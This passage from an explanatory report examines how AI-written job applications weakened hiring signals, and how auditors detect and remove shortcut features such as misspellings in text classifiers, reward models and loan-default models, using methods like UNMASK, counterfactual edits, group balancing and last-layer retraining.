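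In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average pay falls by 5%. Workers as a group lose 4% of their surplus, while employers gain slightly because the lower prices make up for the weaker workers. These changes occur mainly because more able workers tend to have somewhat higher costs (a correlation of 0.19), so they can't easily compete by bidding less, and because the characteristics that employers can still see account for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

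These results are simulated rather than observed. Nobody measured workers' ability, so the model estimates it from their bids and effort, and rates a worker as more able if they spent longer on an application than others with as much to gain. The simulation also removes all the information in proposals, whereas real employers still gave some weight to tailored ones. The results are best read as an estimate of what would be lost if written applications conveyed no information and nothing else changed.

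There was much less disruption in the observed market. Between the two periods, the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by only 3%, and the completion rate by 1%. Cui and colleagues found no clear change in hiring, completion or wages in the months after the tool's launch. Employers could still have made worse hires if AI also helped weaker coders finish their jobs, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether that happened.

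### What else changed

Differences across the three and a half years compared have more than one cause. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so employers had less time for each. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers receiving about 60 applications within a few minutes. The share of applications from workers who had never been hired on the site grew from 13% to 21%. The average job post grew from 93 words to 130, which gives a tailored proposal more details to draw on and may change what a given score means.

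The rise in scores is the easiest change to attribute to the AI writing tool. Galdin and Silbert tracked scores month by month, comparing each worker only with his or her own earlier proposals, so the arrival of new workers can't explain the rise. The average score was stable before ChatGPT and jumped in April 2023, when the tool appeared.

The fall in employers' response to tailoring is harder to attribute to that one tool, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than the original ChatGPT, only a month earlier. Cui and colleagues compared workers whose membership included the tool with workers whose membership did not, and assumed that the effect of GPT-4 had settled within that month. On this assumption, using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. But the 52% fall in the link between tailoring and callbacks comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, so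 it may include some of GPT-4's effect. This matters little for a study of proxies, since both tools make tailoring easier.

A change in what employers want would be a more serious rival explanation. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found that after ChatGPT's release, client demand on Upwork, a similar website, depended less on the information in workers' profiles and more on price in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. If AI does more of the job, clients may care less about who does it, and so pay less for tailoring even if tailoring still reveals ability. This could explain part of the fall from $25.67 to $14.85. It fits less well with the five-star results, because effort still predicted good work almost as strongly as before, while tailoring did not.

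Experiments avoid most of these problems by varying only who can use the tool. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) found that employers and investors judged job applicants and start-up founders 4 to 9% less accurately when those candidates had access to ChatGPT. But accuracy improved for candidates from non-English-speaking countries. One plausible reason is that ChatGPT removed mistakes in their English that had hidden differences in ability.

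## Testing a text classifier for shortcuts

Misspellings can correlate with default in a lender's records without the lender's model using them. The model may get the same information from a better feature, or it may never have learned the pattern. Models also sometimes give a lot of weight to a feature that is only weakly related to the outcome in their training data. An auditor therefore has to test the model as well as the data.

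Comparing a model's scores for texts with and without a feature, or correlating the scores with measures of style, as Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo did, isn't enough to show which features the model uses. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about sentiment. If the negative texts in a test set also contain more typos, a model that penalises typos will give negative texts lower scores even if it ignores sentiment. To separate the two effects, the auditor needs counterfactual edits, such as correcting only the spelling.

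### Patterns written as program code

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) describes a largely automatic way to test both the data and the model for shortcuts. Its main example is natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, on MNLI, a collection of such sentence pairs.

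The search for patterns uses 5,000 of these pairs. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives them in small batches without their labels and proposes recurring surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any pair. For example, one rule is true if the hypothesis contains a word from a list that includes "never", "no" and "didn't". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compares each rule with its description and returns faulty ones for correction. GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, and the researchers kept 172 after removing broken and duplicate ones.

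A rule written in code gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run on a whole loan file. Language models are less dependable. When asked directly whether a pattern was present, Qwen3-32B agreed with the code 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time for patterns that combined several conditions.

A list of suspicious words can miss such combinations. Ravuru and Srivastava also studied online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. The ten single words most strongly associated with the labels were all insults. The rules also picked up mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation.

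### Odds ratios and false discoveries

The next stage finds out which rules go together with a label. For each rule and label, a program counts the cases and calculates the odds ratio:

OR = (a / b) / (c / d)

- a = cases with the pattern and the label
- b = cases with the pattern but without the label
- c = cases without the pattern but with the label
- d = cases with neither

An odds ratio of 1 means that the pattern and the label are unrelated. The ratio is (130/370) / (70/430), or about 2.2, for typos and default in the example of 1,000 borrowers. It is 2.9 for negation words and contradiction in MNLI, probably because the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it.

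A high odds ratio can arise by chance, especially if the pattern is rare. Fisher's exact test gives the p-value, which is the probability of such a strong association if the pattern and the label were unrelated. But testing 172 rules against three labels takes 516 tests, and up to about 26 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no pattern were related to any label.

*UNMASK* handles this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

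p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

and accepts the results up to that rank. The smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0001, the fiftieth below about 0.005. In this case, the largest p-value that passed was 0.004.

Each surviving rule then had to pass again on the 30% of examples the researchers had set aside, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. They ranked the rules that passed by a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision (the share of cases with the pattern that have the label), and kept the top ten.

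### Editing a pattern out of the text

Ravuru and Srivastava first test whether a model uses a pattern by looking at cases where the pattern suggests the wrong label, such as hypotheses that contain "never" but don't contradict the premise. A model that relies on "never" should wrongly predict a contradiction more often for these than for similar cases without the word. All ten patterns passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa, so it ruled none of them out.

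The edits were more selective. GPT-4o rewrites a sentence pair to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The rule itself confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B, which doesn't see the label, then judges the relation afresh, and the program rejects the edit if the answer has changed. For each accepted edit, the researchers calculate the shift in the model's probability for the label that the pattern suggests:

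Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

They average the shifts and divide the average by its standard error:

t = average Δp / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the shifts and n is the number of pairs. Because each text is compared with its own edited version, differences between texts largely cancel out. A pattern counts as confirmed if the average shift is a fall of more than 3 percentage points and the p-value for t is below 0.01. The language models for the whole search and all the edits cost about $10.

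The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These are six of the ten (the shifts appear to be BERT's):

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Average shift (points) | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | 106 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | 93 | yes | yes |
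| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | 421 | yes | yes |
| Word like "all" in one sentence, like "none" in the other | contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | 47 | yes | no |
| "There" or "is" in the premise, "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | 78 | yes | no |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | 27 | no | no |

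The difference between the two models is the best evidence here that a pattern can correlate with the label without a model using it. BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same data, so every odds ratio is the same for both, but RoBERTa's predictions hardly depended on three patterns that BERT used.

The last row is much weaker evidence, although *UNMASK* cites it to show that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that the model uses a pattern. The average shift was almost as large as the one for negation words, but there were only 27 pairs. The researchers calculate that a test with so few pairs would detect an effect of this size about one time in three, so BERT may well use this pattern too.

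The paraphrasing itself could also explain part of the shift for words in common. To leave no more than two shared words, GPT-4o has to reword most of a sentence, which makes the implication harder to recognise even for a model without a shortcut. A paraphrase that kept the shared words would have been a useful control.

### Film reviews

The researchers expected the edits to confirm no patterns for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They found ten patterns in each of two collections of reviews, nearly all of them words of praise or criticism, with an average odds ratio of about 5. Only eight patterns in one collection and five in the other occurred often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average shifts were 0.7 and 0.3 points.

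This result is reassuring about false alarms, but the model may still use words like "terrible". The edits had to keep each review's verdict, so GPT-4o had to leave or add other wording that conveyed the same opinion. The result shows that the model didn't need those particular words when the rest of the review made the opinion clear.

Loan requests raise the same difficulty. The phrase "payday loan" states a fact about the borrower, and removing that fact changes the content of the request. An edit test therefore suits features of form, such as spelling, but not facts about the borrower.

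### Patterns in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search and the statistical tests on RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. Researchers use it to test reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would and then use to train chatbots. Many patterns turned up:

- In prompts about safety, an apology went with the preferred answer (odds ratio 25.5).
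- In mathematics, so did the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" (22.7).
- In a subset about staying on topic, answers of more than 300 words tended to be the rejected ones (6.4).
- In another subset, the names of the school houses in *Harry Potter* went with the preferred answer (3.6), presumably because of a question about them.

None of the 95 candidates passed in a subset about following precise instructions. These results involve no reward model, so they describe only the data. Some of the patterns may also be reasonable to use. For example, an apology often introduces a refusal, which is the right answer to many of the safety prompts.

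In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They had four reward models and a group of people choose between the answers in these pairs. Across the five features, the average correlation between a feature and the choice was 0.36 for the models and −0.12 for the people.

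On the edited pairs for jargon, the trained models disagreed with people's choice more than half the time. An auditor who had looked only at the training data would probably have dismissed jargon as harmless, because when only one of two answers there contained jargon, people had chosen that answer just 54.4% of the time.

A strong preference is not in itself a fault. The reward models nearly always scored the version with a list higher, but people chose that version about as often. For a model that predicts loan default, the closest counterpart to people's choices is the repayment record.

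An effect can also run in an unexpected direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on wrong solutions to school maths problems and on correct solutions in two versions, one nearly three times as long as the other. An older model scored the long versions higher. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *UNMASK* counts only shifts in the direction that the training data suggest, so it would miss this overcorrection.

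### Searching the model's internal features

All these tests start with a feature that a person or a language model has thought of. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches inside the model instead. A classifier's earlier layers turn a text into a list of numbers, v (768 numbers in the standard version of BERT), and the last layer converts v into a prediction.

Applied to a model that sorts loans into "default" and "repaid", the search would work like this:

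1. Take loans that the model was not trained on. Collect those it correctly classified as defaults and those it wrongly classified as defaults.
2. Choose a small number of directions in the space of internal features, and write them as the columns of a matrix A.
3. Replace each loan's v with the closest approximation that uses only those directions, s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv.
4. Adjust A until the unchanged last layer predicts "default" from s for both groups of loans. A penalty on the squared distance between s and v keeps s close to the original.

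The loans in the two groups differ in outcome, so whatever leads to the same prediction for both is unlikely to be a defining feature of default. Zheng and colleagues use held-out data because a model makes too few errors on examples it has memorised. They also focus on the model's most confident predictions, where a shortcut should be easiest to find.

The search doesn't label the directions it finds, so the researchers interpreted each one by looking at the pictures in which it was strongest. For a model that classified birds, one direction matched land backgrounds and another matched water. For photographs of celebrities, the directions matched men and women. The researchers also applied the method to two text collections, but they gave examples of directions only for the pictures. Retraining a model against randomly chosen directions also helped somewhat, so a successful repair doesn't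 prove that the search found the real shortcut.

| | *UNMASK* | *ShortcutProbe* |
|---|---|---|
| Where it searches | the text | the model's internal features |
| Access needed | the model's predictions | the model's weights |
| Result | a named pattern and the size of its effect | a few unnamed directions |
| Can find | spelling, length, words and combinations of these | also tone and features nobody has thought of |
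| Main weakness | misses what a simple rule can't express | doesn't show what a direction stands for |

Loan default creates a further problem for *ShortcutProbe*. In bird photographs, a wrong prediction is a mistake, so it makes sense to ask what misled the model. But a borrower with a 43% risk of default is more likely to repay than to default, and a high-risk rating for someone who then repays may have been sound. Defaulters and repayers who were rated high-risk will often both have heavy debts, so the search could wrongly report debt as a shortcut. The directions it finds are better treated as suggestions for what to test with edits.

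### An illustration: auditing a default model

The following invented example shows how an auditor could adapt these methods to a model that predicts default from loan requests and financial data. It is not an established procedure.

The auditor starts with a list of candidate patterns, some her own and some from a language model that has seen requests but not outcomes:

- at least one word that a spell checker rejects, apart from names and places;
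- fewer than ten words;
- a blessing or a mention of God;
- no capital letters.

The last rule can serve as a check on the test. If the model converts text to lower case, as the BERT model for Lending Club did, capital letters can't affect its predictions, so any shift in them would mean the test has a mistake.

She then calculates odds ratios on equal numbers of defaulters and repayers. *UNMASK* also balanced its examples, and discarded patterns with a precision below 35%. Without balancing, that threshold would exclude even the typo flag in the 1,000-borrower example, because only 26% of the borrowers with typos default. Because of the results for jargon, she also keeps weakly associated patterns if relying on them would be harmful. One example is missing articles, which are typical of some second-language writers.

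Next she selects repaid loans that show the marker, in this case misspellings. These borrowers least deserve a penalty for misspellings because they repaid their loans. In the typo example, the model rates them 12 points riskier than repayers without typos. In real data, such a gap is only a reason to look further, because borrowers who misspell words may also have higher debts, and a model that used only the debts would produce a gap too.

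She corrects the misspelled words one at a time and leaves everything else alone, including the financial data. She also makes a control edit to each original request, replacing a few correctly spelled words with equally common synonyms, such as "buy" for "purchase". If the text score is one input to a larger model, she compares that model's final predictions, because the lender's decisions depend on them.

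Patterns such as length are harder to edit by hand, and a language model may make unrequested changes when editing them. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o make those reviews begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. A reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for evidence that the reward model penalizes reviews that begin with a vowel.

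Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the feature, and to compare the two rewritten versions:

effect = score(rewritten twice) − score(rewritten once)

The second version of that review again began with a vowel, had no typos and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was correctly zero. This method works if the language model makes the same unwanted changes in both directions and if those changes affect the score equally regardless of the rest of the text. An auditor could use it to test the effect of length without accidentally measuring the effect of spelling.

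The auditor then has to check that the content is unchanged. *UNMASK* checks that the correct label is still the same, but the auditor can't do this because a loan request doesn't determine whether the borrower will repay. Instead, she uses a program to compare all numbers, dates and negations in the two versions. For a sample of requests, two people also list the purpose, debts and income mentioned in each version, without knowing which is the original. The auditor discards pairs that differ and reports how many, since the requests with the worst spelling may be the hardest to correct without guessing at their meaning.

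For each remaining loan she calculates

D = predicted risk with corrected spelling − predicted risk with the control edit

Suppose there are 400 loans, the average of D is −2.2 percentage points and its standard deviation is 8. The standard error is 8 / √400 = 0.4, so the 99% confidence interval runs from about −3.2 to −1.2. Before the test, she had written down this decision rule:

- If the whole interval lies below −1 point or above +1, the model depends on spelling.
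- If the whole interval lies between −1 and +1, any dependence is too small to matter.
- In all other cases, the result is inconclusive and she needs more loans.

Here the model depends on spelling. With only 27 loans, the same average would have an interval from about −6.5 to +2.1, which is inconclusive. The rule keeps her from concluding from a small sample that the model doesn't use the pattern. If she tests many patterns, she also has to correct for false discoveries. The one-point threshold is a judgement call, and it would be sensible to count how many applicants move across the lender's approval cut-off when their spelling is corrected.

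The edits don't require a repayment record, so she can repeat them with applicants the lender refused. The selective labels problem therefore doesn't limit this test, as it does most tests of a credit model.

### Style, content and legitimacy

Simple rules can detect a misspelling, but not whether a request sounds careless or resembles ChatGPT's writing. *UNMASK* acknowledges that its method does not cover topic or style. Fein and colleagues measured how closely answers resembled the writing of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the others, and correlated this with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A lender could calculate a similar measure for loan requests, but the result would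 again be only a correlation. Fein and colleagues also warn that this kind of style is hard to remove by itself because it is closely tied to content.

Another option is to describe a style in words. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 pairs of answers to list preferences a reward model might have, then filtered the list with a counterfactual test. Six preferences remained, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. A person or a language model can edit a text to be less polished, but no simple program can confirm that the edit worked.

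Even when a rule can express the pattern, an edit may remove too much or too little. In an *UNMASK* example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o removed four overlapping patterns at once, so the shift can't be used to tell how much each contributed. It also replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The rule no longer detected a negation because "cannot" is not on its list, but BERT could still use the word as one.

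Changes of meaning are less common. A reviewer examined 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. In the sentence pairs, 45 of 50 had kept it, and the failures included edits that softened "never" to "rarely". In a loan request, a change from "never missed a payment" to "rarely missed a payment" would justify predicting a higher risk.

A confirmed dependence may also be legitimate. Among the toxic comments, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" caused the largest shift, lowering the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points. Insults are much of what makes a comment toxic, so a good model should respond to them. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation.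 Even an ideal model has to use negation, although no negation word determines the label by itself.

Some researchers take the stricter view, discussed in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), that in language understanding every simple correlation between an input feature and a label is spurious. That standard is hard to apply to lending, where a model can only work with correlations.

An edit test also doesn't measure whether a marker still predicts the outcome. In the typo example, correcting the typos lowers the model's estimate by 12 points when nobody uses a writing tool and the flag is informative. It lowers the estimate by the same amount when only careless borrowers use one and the flag ranks people in the wrong order.

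## Removing a shortcut once it is known

A lender that has confirmed its model's dependence on misspellings can retrain the model to reduce it. Most methods for this sort the training cases into groups, one for each combination of outcome and marker. In the example of 1,000 borrowers, the groups are:

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 130 | 370 |
| No typos | 70 | 430 |

A rule based on typos gets wrong the 70 borrowers who made no typos but defaulted and the 370 who made typos but repaid. The methods differ in how they make these cases count for more, and in whether the lender has to label the groups beforehand.

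### Balancing the groups

The simplest repair is to train on equally many loans from each group. The smallest group sets the number, so the lender keeps 70 loans from each, or 280 in all. Half of the borrowers with typos have then defaulted, and so have half of those without, so typos alone no longer predict default. To avoid discarding data, the lender can instead minimise a weighted average of the loss, with

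weight = number of loans / (number of groups × size of the loan's group)

This gives a weight of 3.6 to a clean writer who defaulted and 0.6 to one who repaid. Either version needs a group label for every loan it uses.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* that balancing does about as well as more elaborate methods when group labels exist. In their own experiments, models trained on small random subsets of the Waterbirds pictures kept a high average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

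A lender also has to convert the predictions back to the true default rate, because half of the balanced loans are defaults. Balancing can also overcorrect, so that typos lower the predicted risk. Suppose borrowers with typos default more often only because they have higher debts, which the model also receives. A logistic regression trained on the original loans would give typos no weight. In the balanced loans, borrowers with typos still have higher debts but no longer default more often, so the model can fit the data only by giving typos a negative weight. If the regression describes the data correctly, balancing lowers the weight on typos by the logarithm of the odds ratio between typos and default, here log 2.16 = 0.77, whatever the weight was before. The new weight is close to zero only if the other inputs explain almost none of the link between typos and default.

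### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group does worst:

minimise, over the model's weights, the maximum over groups of (average loss in the group)

In practice, training uses all groups at each step but gives more weight to those with high past losses. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this fails by itself in large networks because they can fit every training example perfectly. No group then has any training loss left to reduce, and the poor results appear only on new data. Penalizing large network weights more strongly or stopping training early raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. The method needs a group label for every training example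 and can overfit small groups, as Nguyen (2022) notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*.

If the typo flag is the only input, Group DRO assigns everyone a 50% risk. A lower figure for clean writers would raise the loss for the 70 who defaulted, and a higher one would raise it for the 430 who repaid. This removes the shortcut, but the lender again has to correct the overall level of predicted risk. Grouping borrowers by typos alone would not remove the shortcut, because the original predictions of 26% and 14% already give each of those two groups its lowest possible loss.

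### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR, comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). It works like this:

1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Assemble a smaller dataset with equally many cases from each group.
4. Train a new last layer on it, minimising the ordinary loss.

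Only the cases in the third step need group labels. The method relies on the earlier layers having learned the core features despite the shortcut, which fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that a clean last layer removed most of the added error. But networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

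The balanced cases should be ones the network has not trained on. If it has already memorised them, their loss is close to zero and the new training changes almost nothing.

### Upweighting a first model's errors

*Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids group labels on the training data, though it may still use them on a small validation set to choose settings. A first model, trained in the ordinary way, makes some errors. A second model then minimises

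λ × (sum of losses on the first model's errors) + (sum of losses on all other cases)

with λ above 1. The idea is that a model with a shortcut mostly fails on cases that contradict the shortcut. If the first model overfits, it makes too few errors to learn from, as *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out.

In loan data, most errors are not evidence of a shortcut, because careful borrowers with sound finances sometimes lose their jobs and default. In the typo example, if the first model predicts default only above a 50% risk, it predicts repayment for everyone, so its errors are the 200 defaulters. Multiplying their weight by any λ leaves the odds ratio between typos and default at 2.16, so reweighting does not weaken the shortcut.

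With a cut-off of 20%, the errors are the 370 borrowers with typos who repaid and the 70 without typos who defaulted. Upweighting these borrowers by a factor of λ divides the odds ratio by λ², so λ = 1.47 would cancel the shortcut exactly. At λ = 5 the ratio falls to 0.09, and the second model would treat typos as strong evidence that a borrower will repay. The lender can't find the right λ without knowing who made typos, but the method was supposed to work without that label.

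### Penalising reliance on a feature

A penalty adds a second term to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × (sensitivity to the marker)²

In a logistic regression, the sensitivity is the weight on the typo flag. For a neural network, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a version called RR-ClArC. It compares cases that have the same outcome, some with the marker and some without, and finds the direction in which the network's internal features differ between the two groups. The sensitivity is how much the prediction changes when the internal features move slightly in that direction. The lender needs a representative sample of cases labeled for whether they have the marker.

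Penalties that don't name the marker are much less reliable. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, divided a model's inputs into known causes of the outcome, other causes that nobody had identified, and shortcuts. Since the last two kinds arrive mixed together, they penalised the weights on both and left the known causes alone. They tried this on artificial data with two known causes, two unidentified ones and one shortcut:

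- When the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes, every penalty removed it. The model could get the same information from inputs that carried no penalty.
- When the shortcut was also correlated with the unidentified causes, or was a noisy copy of the outcome, all but one of the penalties failed.

A penalty on the absolute size of weights (L1) made the problem worse in the second situation, because relying on one shortcut incurred a smaller penalty than relying on two real causes. A penalty on squared weights (L2) shrank the weights of the shortcut and the real causes together. The only penalty that worked was one that grows as a feature's estimated causal effect shrinks, but the researchers had set that effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which amounts to specifying in advance which feature to remove.

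They found the same trade-off in MultiNLI, the sentence pairs on which Ravuru and Srivastava trained their models. Penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation words also made the predictions worse. In a neural network, the penalties failed even in the easy situation where they had worked in a linear model.

Loan text is a hard case because misspellings are correlated with carefulness, an unrecorded cause of repayment. A general penalty on the text features would reduce the weight on mentions of payday loans as well as the weight on misspellings.

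### Repairs in UNMASK

Group labels are expensive if people have to assign them. *UNMASK* instead assigns them using the rules that passed its edit test, and compares several repairs on two tasks.

HANS is a test set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis is made up of words from the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of the pairs. For example, the premise "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not entail the hypothesis "The judge thanked the lawyer". A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment labels nearly every pair as entailment, so its accuracy is close to 50%.

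CivilComments consists of online comments, toxic or harmless, some of which mention one of eight demographic identities. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups, and a model's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. A model that has learned to associate the word "Muslim" with toxicity will do badly on harmless comments that mention Muslims.

| Training method for BERT | HANS accuracy | CivilComments worst-group accuracy |
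|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| DFR, last layer only | – | 71.8% |
| DFR, whole network | 56.8% | 67.0% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 58.2% | – |

The best result on HANS, a gain of 12.58 points, came from a product of experts. This method trains the main model alongside a small one whose only input is which surface patterns are present, and multiplies their probabilities. When the patterns alone give the right answer, the combined error is small and the main model learns little from that example. The method uses the mechanism behind gradient starvation to keep the main model from relying on the shortcut. The version that achieved this gain also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

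The repaired BERT still failed on most of the HANS pairs without entailment, which are included to expose the shortcut, although its accuracy on them rose from about 5% to 37%. RoBERTa, which started at 74.5% on the whole test, gained only 4 points.

On CivilComments, DFR with groups from the rules reached 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier experiment with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%, so the rules replaced the demographic labels without lowering this score, although the researchers still needed those labels to measure it. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

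The ranking reverses between the two tasks. Retraining only BERT's last layer for the sentence pairs lowered its score on ordinary pairs by 3.4 points and its accuracy on the worst group there from 62% to 38%. The researchers suggest that a new last layer can't fix shortcuts spread over three labels. *Just Train Twice* helped BERT on HANS but made RoBERTa worse. The researchers left it out on CivilComments because BERT made too few training errors.

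Ravuru and Srivastava also tried repairs on a film review model that had passed their edit test. DFR lowered its accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.9%. A method called LEACE, which erases the patterns' directions from the model's internal features, lowered it to 72.2%. The patterns were words of praise and criticism, so LEACE had removed much of the information the model needed.

### Nine image datasets under the same conditions

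Methods for removing shortcuts usually look good in the papers that introduce them, partly because each paper chooses its own data. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods on the same biased networks. Their nine datasets covered artificial squares, two tasks with celebrity faces, tissue samples from two hospitals and microscope images of ovarian follicles. All but the follicles came in two versions, which differed in how the markers were distributed.

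They deliberately kept the data scarce. Each dataset except the follicles had 800 training images, with eight in the smallest group, and 200 images for choosing settings, with two in the smallest group. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups and then over the nine datasets. Methods that need group labels were given correct ones.

| Method | Average accuracy | Datasets where it did best |
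|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | – |
| DFR | 68.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 0 |
| P-ClArC (removes the marker's direction) | 75.2% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC (penalises sensitivity to it) | 78.9% | 2 |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 84.1% | 6 |

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation edits each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. The method needs no group labels, but its teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which gave it an advantage over the other methods, which never saw that data. Bender is also one of the method's inventors, so the size of its lead deserves some caution.

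DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender gave it 32 of the network's training images instead of the held-out data it normally uses, and the network usually classified all 32 correctly from the start. For the follicles, with 93 images per group, DFR raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

Two of the strongest methods, RR-ClArC and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, gave no improvement on one version of the tissue samples. RR-ClArC was also very sensitive to its settings, and with two validation images per small group, choosing good settings was partly luck. The researchers also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of what the network had relied on, but this produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets.

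The study covers only pictures, and Delzer and Bender say the results may not carry over to text or tables. However, a lender can find misspellings with a spell checker far more easily than they can find a faint watermark with clustering.

### Choosing a repair for loan text

Balancing the data on a marker leaves some lenders, but not all, with groups that are too small. Prosper's records contain about 6,800 defaults, so even a marker that appears in one request in ten would leave hundreds of loans in each group. At the German furniture shop, only about 180 customers with a bureau score both mistyped their email address and defaulted, so balancing on that marker would reduce some 255,000 orders to about 720. The Chinese bank had only 60 defaulters, too few to balance the data and still have enough left for a test.

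Dropping the text doesn't require dividing the data into groups. The loan studies have in effect tested dropping it, since each compared models with and without text. Without the text, AUC fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points when the requests were in their original form, but hardly at all when ChatGPT had rewritten them and the model had not been retrained. Dropping the text also discards facts, such as a payday loan that the credit file doesn't show.

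Training on rewritten text keeps more of those facts. Cong and colleagues also tested this on Prosper loans in simulation, and the AUC recovered fully. Retraining adapts the model to the new texts but doesn't stop it from relying on style, so it can fail again when the next writing tool removes the remaining errors.

A lender can train a model not to rely on spelling by adding edited copies of past requests to the training data, each with the original repayment outcome, because editing a text doesn't change whether the borrower repaid. The lender needs to both correct the texts with typos and add typos to the clean ones. In the typo example, adding a corrected copy of each request with typos raises the default rate among clean texts from 14% to 20%, but the rate among texts with typos stays at 26%. Both rates become 20% only when the lender also adds a copy with typos of each clean request.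 A simpler option is to run the same spelling corrector on every request, both in training and in use.

Reweighting by group keeps the original texts intact. The evidence for it here comes from other fields, since neither *UNMASK* nor Delzer and Bender used loan data. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo gave defaulters extra weight in their Lending Club data, but this balances only the outcome and doesn't change the odds ratio between misspellings and default. For a lender with enough defaults, trying DFR on a model like theirs would take little compute, since they had already frozen 11 of BERT's 12 layers.

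Successfully removing a shortcut lowers accuracy for as long as the marker still predicts the outcome. When the typo flag is the only input, dropping it lowers AUC by 9.4 points if nobody uses a writing tool and raises it by 3.1 points if only careless borrowers do. A lender that cares only about ranking borrowers accurately should drop the flag only if the second situation is at least three times as likely as the first. A lender that also wants to avoid overcharging second-language writers has a reason to drop it at lower odds.

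Worst-group accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that gives nobody a default probability above 50% gets every defaulter wrong. Comparing the AUC on original and corrected requests would be more useful, as would repeating the edit test, including for markers that the repair didn't target. A model that can no longer use misspellings may rely more on missing punctuation or short sentences, which can indicate the same trait and disappear when applicants use the same writing tool.
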